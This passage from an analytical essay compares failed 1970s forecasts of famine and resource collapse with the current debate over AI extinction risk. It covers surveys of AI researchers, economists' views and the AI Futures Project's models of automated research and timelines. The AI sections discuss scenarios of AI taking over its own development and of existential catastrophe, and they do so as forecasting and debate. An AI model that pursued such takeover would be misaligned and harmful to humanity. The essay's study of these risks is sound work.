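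| Carbon dioxide | A third above the preindustrial level | Too uncertain to justify costly action | About a third above | *Global 2000* |
| Species | Up to 20 percent lost | No evidence for such a loss | No such loss documented, but wildlife much reduced | Neither |
| Pollution | Worse | Better | Better in rich countries, worse in many Asian cities | Neither |

The figure for forest loss comes from the Earth Policy Institute, an environmental group with no reason to understate it. Lower estimates were already available in 1980, so the Global 2000 Report probably started from too high a figure. Its defenders could argue instead that its forecast assumed unchanged policies and that its warnings helped change them. According to Moore, AID did raise its spending on forestry abroad from $71 million in 1979 to $124 million in 1983, but a program that size could hardly have halved the world's forest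 losses.

The wildlife losses are a bigger problem for Simon and Kahn. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2002* estimated that its index of forest, freshwater and marine species fell by about 37 percent between 1970 and 2000. The index tracks the size of animal populations, not extinctions, so it does not confirm the Global 2000 Report's forecast of species loss, but it does count against Simon and Kahn's prediction of a more stable natural world.

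Simon and Kahn were weakest on climate. They wrote that recent changes "may reasonably be viewed as normal oscillation" and that any problems from carbon dioxide lay well beyond 2000. They did see those possible problems as an argument for nuclear power, but they expected nuclear electricity to be cheap and attractive, and American utilities ordered no new reactors for the rest of the century. They also saw no proven threat to human life from acid rain. Later research found that the sulfur pollution that causes it also forms fine particles that kill people, and the health benefits of the American controls adopted in 1990 far exceeded their cost.

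Simon and Kahn's error about farmland is less worrying, because food per person, the outcome they cared about, still rose. They expected farmland to keep expanding quickly because it had done so in the preceding decades. The expansion slowed instead, partly because farmers were getting much more food from each hectare.

By 2000 the United Nations was reporting serious damage in several areas that Simon and Kahn had been reassuring about. edie's *Water shortage and global warming pose highest risks* summarizes the UN assessment, which described tropical forests and fisheries as overexploited and air pollution as a crisis in many major cities. Simon and Kahn had conceded that pollution might rise during early industrialization but expected it to fall as countries became richer. Chinese cities have since followed this pattern, though only after decades of very dirty air.

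A comparison for a single year has limits. *Beyond Neo-Malthusians and Cornucopians* (2005), a reply to Chenoweth and Feitelson, warned of the pitfalls in using near-term results to test long-term projections, and said the comparison did little to settle the wider debate. A country can pump out its groundwater for thirty years and have excellent harvests until the wells run dry. This is a good reason not to treat the table as conclusive about the twenty-first century, but the forecasts of food and oil prices were for the years up to 2000, so it does not excuse their errors.

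### The metals bet

Simon's bet with Ehrlich was a much narrower test. *The Simon-Ehrlich wager 25 years on* (Desrochers, 2015) recounts that in 1980 Simon offered to bet $10,000 that the cost of raw materials not controlled by governments would not rise in the long run. The other side could choose any period of a year or more. Ehrlich accepted with Holdren and John Harte, a physicist at Berkeley.

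For its bet with Simon, Ehrlich's group chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten at September 1980 prices. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the group the difference. If they cost less, the group would pay him the difference. The group could lose at most $1,000, while Simon's possible loss was unlimited.

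The inflation-adjusted prices of all five metals fell, and in October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07. The metals' combined price had fallen by almost 58 percent, more than the average of 40 percent given in the tribute *Julian Simon Remembered*. Simon would have won even without the adjustment for inflation.

Simon was also lucky with the timing of the bet, which began after a decade of high commodity prices and shortly before a deep recession. Tin became much cheaper after 1985, when an international cartel supporting its price ran out of money. Economists later reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won more than 60 percent of the time.

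That result does not mean that metals usually became scarcer. Because the bet put equal sums into each metal, a large rise in one could outweigh a large fall in another. Suppose one metal triples in price and another falls to a third of its price. If $200 went into each, the first holding is now worth $600 and the second $67, for a total of $667 on an original $400. Ehrlich's side would win by a wide margin even though the two prices changed by the same proportion. The reruns show that one decade of prices was weak evidence for either man's theory.

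Pooley and Tupy (2018), who share Simon's outlook, used a longer period and more materials. They found that the prices of 50 commodities fell by 64.7 percent between 1980 and 2017 relative to the world's average hourly income. Part of that fall reflects higher incomes. Hourly income rose by roughly 80 percent and prices fell by roughly 36 percent after inflation, so an hour's work bought almost three times as much. This supports Simon's claim that people would find resources easier to afford. It is weaker evidence that resources became more plentiful, and the period again begins in 1980, when prices were high.

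In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon another bet, on fifteen trends including rising temperatures, more carbon dioxide in the air and less virgin tropical forest. Simon declined. He was willing to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy, but not on the condition of the environment. Over the next ten years temperatures, carbon dioxide levels and world life expectancy all rose.

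## How far the experts agreed

The warnings of 1968 to 1980 combined several claims, and many experts accepted one while rejecting another. Coale, for instance, thought rapid population growth was slowing India's development, but in 1968 he told fellow demographers that the United States should not start a campaign for fewer births. The table lists each claim separately, with what appears to have been the majority view in each group of experts during the 1970s.

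| Claim | Economists | Demographers | Ecologists | Global modelers | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid population growth slows development in poor countries | Agreed, but split by the 1980s | Agreed | Unknown | Unknown | Split, but mostly agreed by 1984 |
| Growth of population and industry damages the environment | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed |
| Population growth is the main cause of that damage | Unknown | Rejected | Split | Unknown | Split |
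| Key minerals will run out within decades | Rejected | Unknown | Unknown | Split | Split |
| Industrial society will collapse within a century unless growth stops | Rejected | Probably rejected | Unknown | Split | Rejected |

Most of these entries rest on reviews, official reports and the writings of leading figures, because hardly anyone surveyed expert opinion at the time. The evidence is thinnest for ecologists, because most of them wrote nothing about minerals or collapse, though Ehrlich and a few others wrote a great deal about both.

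There is no good evidence that most members of any of the five groups expected industrial society to collapse. The first two claims came much closer to a consensus, and later research has weakened the first without overturning it. Experts came closest to a mistaken consensus in their 1980 forecasts of high oil prices, a much milder prospect than collapse.

### Signed statements

Several groups collected signatures to show that scientists agreed. The largest effort of the period began at a meeting in Menton, France, called by the peace movement Dai Dong. The resulting message, *To our 3½ billion neighbours on planet Earth* (UNESCO Courier, 1971), warned of "the possibility of the extinction, or virtual extinction, of human life on Earth." By May 1971, when six of the signers handed it to the UN secretary-general, 2,200 scientists from 23 countries had signed it.

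The signers listed four dangers: pollution, resource depletion, overpopulation and war. They wrote that the world was already beginning to run short of some critical materials, but they named none and gave no dates. They also asked for a halt to inessential new technologies with unpredictable effects, including new plastics and large nuclear power projects. A biologist mainly afraid of nuclear war could have signed the statement without having a view on the supply of copper or tin.

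The best-known signers of the message included Ehrlich, the biologist Julian Huxley, the anthropologist Margaret Mead and four Nobel laureates. The organizers circulated it among biologists and environmental scientists, so the number of signatures doesn't show what economists or demographers thought. It is also weak evidence of what biologists thought, because nobody reported how many had declined to sign.

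*A Blueprint for Survival*, published in January 1972 by the British magazine *The Ecologist*, had far fewer endorsers. *What can we learn from a 50 year old Blueprint?* (2022) puts the number at 33 scientists and other notable figures, including the economist E. J. Mishan. The magazine's editors proposed a hundred-year plan to break society into small communities and retreat from industrial growth. Two months later Robert Allen, one of the two main authors, wrote that if consumption kept growing at the same rate, existing reserves of all but a few metals would run out within fifty years. He expected new discoveries to delay this only briefly.

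*Nature* answered the *Blueprint* with an editorial headed "The Case against Hysteria", and the Sussex researchers dismissed it as doomsday literature. Even its supporters had reservations. Gabor, the physicist who had defended Forrester's model, wrote to the magazine that he could find no hysteria in the document. But he thought communities of 500 people were much too small for a high civilization, opposed the proposed tax on power, and was glad that the *Blueprint* had not cited Ehrlich.

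The statements of the early 1990s had more distinguished backers. In the World Scientists' Warning to Humanity, the physicist Kendall (1992) wrote that people and the natural world were "on a collision course". Over 1,700 senior scientists signed it, including 104 Nobel laureates. Their eminence showed that concern about the environment was respectable, but a prize for work on particle physics or enzymes did not make a signatory an authority on population.

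The officers of the Royal Society and the US National Academy of Sciences issued their joint statement in the same year. Its main sentence, which Keyfitz (1993) quotes in *Are There Ecological Limits to Population?*, was that if the population forecasts were right and people went on behaving as they did, science and technology "may not be able to prevent" irreversible damage to the environment or continued poverty for much of the world. The officers asked for faster economic development as well as an earlier end to population growth, which separates their statement from the *Blueprint*. They also blamed wasteful consumption and harmful practices for the environmental crisis, so Merchant (2022) goes too far in *Environmental Malthusianism and demography* by writing that the statement laid the blame on population growth.

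At a meeting in New Delhi in October 1993, 58 academies went further and called for zero population growth within the lifetime of their members' children. The African Academy of Sciences declined to sign. It said that population remained an important resource for development in Africa, much as several governments had argued at Bucharest.

The three later statements show that many eminent natural scientists were still worried after the famines and shortages forecast for the 1970s failed to occur, though by then mostly about the environment. The statements cannot establish what scientists believed during the 1970s.

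### Surveys

Nobody seems to have polled economists, demographers or ecologists on these claims during the 1970s, as researchers now poll AI specialists about its risks. The nearest substitute is a survey that covers only demographers. For *Population and Climate Change*, Van Dalen and Henkens (2021) surveyed members of the European Association for Population Studies in early 2020 and received 220 replies from 737 members.

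In a 2020 survey, 31 percent of those who answered agreed that the world's population exceeded the earth's carrying capacity, meaning the number of people it can support, and 45 percent disagreed. In a 2009 survey of demographers with the same question, 33 percent agreed and 49 percent disagreed. The 2020 respondents were almost evenly divided on whether reducing the population was a crucial step in reducing carbon dioxide emissions, with 36 percent for and 34 percent against.

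The same people agreed on other matters. When van Dalen and Henkens asked them whether climate change was primarily the result of human action, 91 percent said yes. Their division over population therefore probably reflects real disagreement and not just academic caution. They disagree partly because carrying capacity depends on how people live and what technology they have. Merchant reports estimates of it ranging from 500 million people to well over a trillion.

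Experts would not necessarily have given the same answers in 1972, when population was growing by 2 percent a year and nobody knew that the rate had just peaked. A poll of demographers that year might well have found more alarm.

### The modelers compare notes

The builders of global models were the group most likely to believe forecasts of collapse, and they left the fullest record of their own disagreements. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research center near Vienna founded seven months after *The Limits to Growth* came out, held a series of conferences at which each team presented its model. For the sixth conference, the organizers sent a questionnaire to the builders of seven models. *Groping in the Dark* (Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann, 1982) contains the replies and the arguments that followed. Donella Meadows, one of the book's editors, was also one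 of the modelers under examination.

The modelers agreed that population and physical capital could not grow forever and that conditions would worsen for most people if existing policies continued. Collapse was not among their common conclusions. There was plenty of partial information, "which optimists read optimistically and pessimists read pessimistically," but the modelers agreed that nobody had reliable, complete information on how much more growth the environment could absorb.

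By the end of the 1970s, the people who built global models still had not agreed on how far ahead a model can forecast, how to represent technology, prices and population, what to do when crucial data are missing, or how to test a finished model. Critics, including Nordhaus, had raised nearly all of these points against World2 and World3 in 1973.

Keyfitz's summary of the seven models' results seems to divide them into those that predicted collapse and those that did not. Forrester and the Meadows team found that the world industrial system would collapse unless something limited its growth. Mihajlo Mesarovic and Eduard Pestel, who built the Club of Rome's second model, saw a need for international cooperation. The Bariloche group thought aid would be enough, and a Japanese team expected harmonious growth if more investment went to poor countries.

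But the models covered such different things that the count means little. The Japanese model ran only to 1985, so it could not have shown a collapse in the twenty-first century, while World3 ran to 2100. Only two of the seven models calculated pollution. Two had no energy or mineral resources. Four took population from outside forecasts, so changes in food or incomes within the model could not affect it. World3 had neither prices nor trade. Each team had left out some processes that might have changed its model's results.

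Donella Meadows's reply, which also gave Dennis Meadows's views, was cautious. She divided the future into a short term of perhaps five years and a long term that begins after about twenty. In the short term, one can in theory predict events but hardly change them, because they follow from decisions already made. In the long term, policy can change a great deal, and "because it can be affected, it cannot be predicted." She still thought that physical laws set limits, so she had not given up the argument of *The Limits to Growth*. But she believed that people understood their own societies so poorly that global models were most useful for basic research. The editors, of whom she was one, introduced her as one of the most skeptical of the global modelers.

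### Economists and biologists

Population experts had been drawing opposite conclusions from the same figures since long before 1968. Merchant describes how American population growth slowed after the First World War. The biologist Raymond Pearl believed that populations grow until they press on their food supply, so he took the slowdown as a sign that the country was nearly full. Louis Dublin and Alfred Lotka, statisticians at an insurance company, looked at birth and death rates by age and expected the population to begin shrinking. In the 1930s the population grew more slowly than the biologists had predicted, although food was plentiful. The statisticians' methods became the basis of modern demography.

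Keyfitz, who knew both camps, thought that by the 1990s economists and biologists could barely hold a conversation. Economists work with months and years, while biologists work with thousands or millions of years. An economist calls oil extraction "production", but an ecologist is inclined to call it "destruction". Each profession warns against interfering with a system that nobody fully understands, but biologists mean that people should stop disturbing the ecosystem, and economists mean that governments should not slow the economy.

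Biologists and economists also differ over how much to trust in luck. Biologists know that mammals spent about a hundred million years as small animals in a world of dinosaurs, and that humans might easily never have appeared. They see no guarantee in that history that things will keep improving. Economists have seen two centuries of rising incomes, and they have good reason to value confidence because people, unlike bacteria, respond to forecasts about them. People who expect growth invest and so help to bring it about, while a gloomy forecast can hurt an economy.

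Keyfitz saw an irony in the economists' optimism. They relied on natural scientists to invent whatever a larger population would need, but in a 1992 joint statement the leaders of two major scientific academies expressed doubt that science could do so.

The experts also had no good way to settle the matter. Keyfitz (1991), in *Population and Development Within the Ecosphere*, points out that journals and referees resolve most disputes within a discipline, while disputes between disciplines go to officials, who can pick whichever experts give the advice they want. The reviews of *The Limits to Growth* support his point. Boyd, Nordhaus and the Sussex group each published in a different field's journals, and Forrester replied to Nordhaus in a journal from yet another field.

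He also noticed an ambiguity that makes it hard to tell who believed what. Economists often wrote that the evidence showed little relation between population growth and income growth. This can mean that the data are too poor to reveal an effect, or that the data show the effect is small. The data were in fact too poor, but readers often took the sentence to mean that the effect was small, and so counted economists who had only reported a weak test as believing that population growth was harmless.

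The division between disciplines was less clear than Keyfitz's account suggests. Daly, Georgescu-Roegen and Mishan were economists, and Commoner was a biologist who thought population mattered much less than Ehrlich did. Different time scales do not explain the dispute over minerals either. Shortages were predicted within decades, a period economists are used to studying, and the economists were mostly right on that question.

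### Why the alarmed were better known

Demographers had a low opinion of the popular warnings. At the 1970 meeting of the Population Association of America, Notestein showed that pollution had grown much faster than population and called population control a distraction from attacking pollution directly. Philip Hauser of the University of Chicago described talk of a population explosion as a smoke screen that hid problems such as slums and racism. Coale had observed in 1968 that a country with half as many people could still poison its air and water by dumping waste without restriction.

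Merchant found archival records in which Bernard Berelson, the president of the Population Council, described Ehrlich's organization, Zero Population Growth, in 1970 as "a cult paying lip service to ecology but rather lightly based in science." Ehrlich had already told an associate that the council's leaders hated him.

Merchant and Grace (2024) write in *Attending to history in climate change–demography research* that demographers rarely aired their objections in public because popular alarm created support for their own programs to lower birth rates in poor countries. The Population Council had worked since the 1950s with groups that wanted to limit population for the sake of the environment, and had helped one of them get a grant. Because both sides wanted money for family planning, neither had much to gain from a public quarrel.

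The motive is plausible, though Merchant calls it only likely. The silence was also not complete. In 1970 Notestein refused to review a textbook by Ehrlich because, he said, he had been saying nasty things about Ehrlich in public and nobody would believe the review was fair.

Those alarmed by population growth had a gifted publicist in Hugh Moore, a businessman who issued a pamphlet called *The Population Bomb* in 1954 and kept it in print for fifteen years. In the late 1960s he and his allies bought newspaper advertisements that blamed population growth for crime and dirty water. One began, "Have you ever been mugged?" Ehrlich used the pamphlet's title for his 1968 book, and Moore mailed copies of the book to his supporters. Ehrlich's book had sold more than three million copies by 1990, according to *The Post War Intellectual Roots of the Population Bomb*. Coale's answer appeared in *Population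 Index*, which few people outside demography read.

Merchant complains that historians sometimes cite Kingsley Davis, a famous demographer who joined the board of Zero Population Growth, as if he spoke for his field. Davis was the only prominent demographer on that board, and his views had moved away from the mainstream of the profession. Merchant calls the result an "illusion of scientific consensus." Her evidence comes mostly from the letters and speeches of the field's leaders, so it proves there was serious dissent but doesn't show how many ordinary demographers shared it.

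### The case for a consensus on the milder claims

The first claim in the table supports a good argument that the experts had reached a consensus, because the people who studied it broadly agreed on it. Keyfitz reviewed the standard postwar books on economic development, by Arthur Lewis, Gunnar Myrdal and Benjamin Higgins. None of them questioned that population growth was a clear drawback beyond a moderate density, which most poor countries had already passed. In 1971 the economist Joseph Spengler told American demographers that output per head would be higher if population stopped growing, for much the same reasons that Coale and Hoover had given for India. The National Academy reports of 1963 and 1971 took the same general view.

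Merchant's history gives a reason to discount some of that agreement. In *American Demographers and Global Population Policy in the Postwar World*, she argues that American philanthropies built up demography as an ally and then used its scientific authority to promote population control abroad. The Population Council, which became the field's largest source of money, also funded the Academy's 1963 panel. By her account, that panel repeated the results of Coale and Hoover's simulation of India without doing further research. Multiple reports that rely on the same simulation provide little more evidence than the simulation itself.

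But sponsors were not the only reason for the agreement. The Academy's 1986 panel, which had much better data, still found a benefit from slower population growth, though a smaller one. Merchant also objects that Coale and Hoover's assumptions entirely determined their result, but this is true of any simulation and does not make the assumptions wrong. The experts of 1970 seem to have been right that slower growth would help, but too confident about how much.

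The experts did not agree, however, on what governments should do about population growth. Before the Bucharest conference, the American delegation wanted every country to set a birth-rate target, while the Population Council's demographers wanted governments only to make contraception available to people who asked for it. Ehrlich thought voluntary programs were too slow, but Coale thought forcing people to use contraceptives was more likely to topple a government than to lower the birth rate.

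Almost everyone also accepted the general claim that more people and more factories could do more environmental damage. But Commoner and most leading demographers disagreed with Ehrlich that population was the main cause, and most economists disagreed with the Meadows team that only an end to growth would prevent collapse.

An outsider in 1972 could easily have missed these distinctions. Demographers said publicly that birth rates in poor countries should fall, but mostly kept their objections to Ehrlich to their own meetings. Newspaper readers who heard that experts were worried about population could not easily tell that most of these experts were worried about schools and savings in India rather than the end of industrial society.

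## Economists and modelers in the dispute over AI risk

Since 2023, several writers have cited the failed forecasts of famine and shortage as a reason to dismiss warnings that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) likens Ehrlich to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who expects the first superhuman AI to kill everyone. James Lewis's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, lists the population bomb and peak oil among catastrophes that never occurred. In *Why I am an Opt'AI'mist* (The Economic Times, 2025), the columnist Swaminathan Aiyar relies on Simon's bet with Ehrlich. Soon after Ehrlich died in March 2026, an essay in Breaking Views NZ by Roger Partridge, who chairs a New Zealand research institute, listed him among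 a series of false prophets, most recently the people who expect AI to abolish work.

### The precedent as an argument

None of these writers spells out the reasoning in full. As a case against trusting experts on AI, it would go roughly like this:

1. Many experts now say that AI could cause human extinction.
2. Around 1970, many experts said that growth would end in mass famine or collapse.
3. They were wrong.
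4. So the experts' warnings about AI are weak evidence of danger.

The second premise is ambiguous. If "many experts" means some eminent scientists, it is true, but then the argument only gives a reason to discount eminence. It would give a reason to discount agreement among specialists only if specialists had agreed in the 1970s that collapse was coming, and there is no good evidence that they did. Economists and others published detailed objections to the warnings almost at once, and they were right about most of the near-term forecasts. Their record is a reason to listen when specialists criticize a warning, rather than to distrust specialists.

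Lewis's version does not depend on a consensus. He argues that people keep predicting catastrophes that don't happen. But his list of failed warnings cannot show how often warnings fail, because it leaves out successful ones, such as the warning about the ozone layer. He also makes an exception for nuclear war, which he accepts once threatened humanity's existence. Even a complete list could not include human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Still, the false alarms justify asking anyone who predicts disaster for a mechanism and some evidence.

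Pessimists Archive asks, more fairly, how long the world has to go on before Yudkowsky admits a mistake. It also points to the harm done by acting on false warnings, blaming Ehrlich's ideas for forced sterilization in India and the one-child policy in China. That blame is only partly justified. India's family planning program began 16 years before *The Population Bomb* appeared. In China, the missile scientist Song Jian argued for the one-child policy with population projections inspired by European work in the Club of Rome's style, so the modelers influenced that policy more than Ehrlich did.

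Partridge repeats a common mistake when he writes that the Club of Rome expected copper, lead, zinc and tin to run out before 2000. Those dates come from the same table that showed oil lasting until 1990, and they apply only if nobody finds any more ore. With five times the known reserves, the table showed each metal lasting roughly fifty years or more.

### What AI researchers believe

AI researchers have answered far more polls than ecologists or demographers did in the 1970s, but the results depend heavily on the question. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. In an earlier survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten said that AI should not advance as quickly as possible, while 29 percent said it should. Support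 for slowing down may have grown between the two surveys, but the questions were different.

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Extinction was not the main answer, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports that 3 percent named it, compared with 11 percent for malicious use, 9 percent for misinformation and 7 percent for job losses.

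That headline misreads the result, because a person can worry most about misinformation and still think extinction possible. In an older survey, the research group AI Impacts asked about the probability directly. In October 2023 it wrote to 18,459 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 (15 percent) replied. It asked 1,321 of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Since half the answers were 5 percent or lower, the other half must have averaged at least 27 percent. A large group of respondents therefore thought the risk was small, while a smaller group thought it was very large.

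Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to take part in the survey because he thought its questions assumed the viewpoint of people who fear extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Katja Grace, who runs the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings. Nobody can know what the 85 percent who didn't reply would have said. Self-selection can be much stronger in other groups. Before a public event at Harvard on the same subject, the audience's average estimate was 50.5 percent, three times the researchers' average.

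Signatures show that the signers are concerned, but they do not measure how common that concern is. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it. The signers, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to help develop ways to slow progress if necessary, but they did not say that disaster was likely.

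*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several personal estimates. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Because these estimates differ in time frame and conditions, averaging them would be meaningless.

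Far more AI researchers therefore think catastrophe is possible than think it is probable. The claim that AI experts predict extinction overstates expert agreement, as does the claim that the experts of 1972 predicted collapse.

### Economists on growth and extinction

Economists' views on AI risk are harder to count, and the best evidence is what individuals have written. Economists disagree first about how much AI will change the economy. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the Nobel prize in 2024, estimated that year that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over a decade. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that he assumed companies would profitably hand to AI, just under 5 percent, by an assumed saving of roughly 15 percent on each. In May 2026, according to Breaking Views NZ, he said he still saw no material effect on employment in the data.

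Acemoglu's arithmetic is sound, but it treats AI as a single improvement of fixed size. Kneese and Ridker made the same objection to World3 in 1972, because its modelers let industry compound while technology improved in steps. In the dispute over AI, it is an economist who limits technological improvement, while AI modelers assume it compounds.

Partridge thinks economists have been right to be optimistic for two centuries. He cites Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize for a theory in which innovation destroys old jobs and creates more productive ones. American employment grew from 124 million in 1995 to 158 million in early 2020, although the writer Jeremy Rifkin had predicted the end of work. Partridge admits one exception, the working horse, which had no other use once engines could pull loads. People kept finding work because no machine could do everything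 they could. If AI eventually can, the history of earlier machines will be a poor guide to wages, and what happened to horses will be a better one. The dispute is over whether AI will reach that point, which past employment figures can't show.

Aiyar's appeal to ingenuity has a similar weakness. Simon and the Sussex researchers expected invention to keep overcoming obstacles, as it has in AI. Their view of progress is a reason to expect very capable machines, but it supports Aiyar's confidence only if people get better at controlling AI as fast as they get better at building it.

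Charles Jones of Stanford has argued that economists should take warnings of human extinction from AI seriously. American agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million, based on what people pay to avoid small risks. Removing a 1 percent risk of death is therefore worth over $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. Jones concluded in 2025 that even modest probabilities of extinction could justify spending a good deal of national income on safety. His calculation estimates the value of avoiding a given risk, but he had to rely on AI experts for the size of that risk.

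Tyler Cowen of George Mason University is more skeptical. He complained in a 2023 interview that climate scientists had published many models, while those who feared AI had not produced one showing how the world would end. Nordhaus, who had accused Forrester of modeling without data, later looked for signs that computers were about to make economic growth explode, and concluded in 2021 that such an explosion was not near.

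In *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don’t Get It* (2026), Charles Ferguson, a technology investor and filmmaker, accuses young technologists of exaggerating AI's benefits and mainstream economists of tunnel vision.

### A model of automated research

The nearest counterpart to World3 comes from the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters. The group became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. The authors called 2027 the most likely year, but their median estimates were later. In December 2025 the group published a more elaborate computer model.

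Like World3, the model consists of linked equations and contains a feedback loop. It multiplies the computing power used to train an AI by the efficiency of the training methods to get "effective compute", which determines how much programming AI can do. Programming labor and computing power determine how many experiments a company can run, and the company's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments, determines how much it learns from them. What it learns makes training more efficient, which increases effective compute. Once AI takes over the programming and then the choice of experiments, the loop can run without human researchers.

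In a simplified example of the loop, AI does all the research, and it can do twice as much whenever its efficiency doubles. New ideas also get harder to find, so each doubling takes more research than the last. If it takes 1.7 times as much, the next doubling arrives in 85 percent of the time (1.7 ÷ 2), and progress accelerates. If it takes 2.4 times as much, the next doubling takes 120 percent of the time, and progress slows down. A moderate change in this poorly known number can therefore determine whether progress accelerates or slows down.

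Computing power also matters, because a million automated researchers will mostly wait for computers if they cannot learn much without large experiments. Substitution mattered in the same way in Nordhaus's 1992 model, whose small economy was safe only if labor and capital could replace natural resources. By then economists had equations for substitution and for ideas that get harder to find. The AI modelers use versions of these equations, whereas Forrester and the Meadows team largely ignored economists' equations.

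Lee and Thompson (2026), in *The five most important debates in AI right now*, list recursive self-improvement among the questions people are still arguing about. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects it to bring superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees no sign of it. Patel agrees that AI models lack some basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive.

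### Criticism of the curve

The best-known criticism concerned the simpler model behind *AI 2027*. That model extrapolated AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had found that this horizon doubled every several months. In part of the forecast, each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before.

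In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal pointed out that this curve makes the horizon infinite within about four years, whatever it was at the start. If the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, even infinitely many doublings take only 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months. A target ten doublings away is reached after 33 months, and one twenty doublings away, which is about a thousand times more demanding, is reached after 44. The model would therefore have predicted rapid automation almost regardless of how capable AI was when the forecast began. Shubik had made a related complaint about World2 in 1972, arguing that a model that hardly responds to its inputs may use the wrong variables.

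Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the corrections but defended the accelerating curve. An AI that can match people at tasks of any length effectively has an infinite horizon, so if such an AI is possible, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. That is a good reason to allow for acceleration, but it doesn't show when the acceleration starts or that 10 percent is the right figure.

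The group conceded more in August 2026, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". They said that nobody knew what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon was enough, and that people still disagreed strongly about the shape of the curve. The group now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds programmers up. It assumed that the extra speed doubles at regular intervals, so programmers who work 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI will later work 2 times as fast, then 3 times and then 5.

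### The revision of November 2026

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, an event the scenario placed 21 months after publication, at the beginning of 2027, would take about 32 months and fall at the end of that year. Later data raised the figure to about 75 percent. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028.

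A much larger change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of such a speed-up by November below 4 percent.

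They then estimated when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They used several methods:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on a capability index | July to December 2027 |
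| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | 2027 |
| Run the main model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

All of them now expect this to happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform the best experts at almost all tasks before 2028.

The six methods agree fairly well, but several depend on recent figures from a single company, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence. Lifland and colleagues also warn that staff may overstate how much AI helps them. The reports that repeated Coale and Hoover's results for India were not independent evidence either.

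Keeping only the runs that match the new estimate is reasonable if the model is sound, but the surprise is also evidence that it isn't. Suppose someone was 90 percent confident in the model, and thought a speed-up of this size had a 4 percent chance if the model was right and a 20 percent chance if it was wrong. After seeing the speed-up, their confidence should drop to about 64 percent (0.9 × 0.04 / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.2)). Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion, and they might also have given METR's rough estimate too much weight. Still, they published their error within days of METR's report and named a date that others can check in about a year, whereas the Meadows team kept nearly the same results for twenty years.

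Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by Patel (2026), Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, though he expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed next year. Both thought their probabilities were not hugely different and that society needed a plan in either case, whereas Simon and Ehrlich never came that close to agreeing.

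Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people, and how much it matters that current ones mostly seem pleasant. The AI Futures timelines model can't settle that question because it calculates only when AI will reach certain abilities, whereas World3 simulated the collapse itself. The group's belief that companies are not on track to make such an AI safe is a separate judgment, and someone could accept every date in the table but reject that belief.

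### The record of AI forecasts

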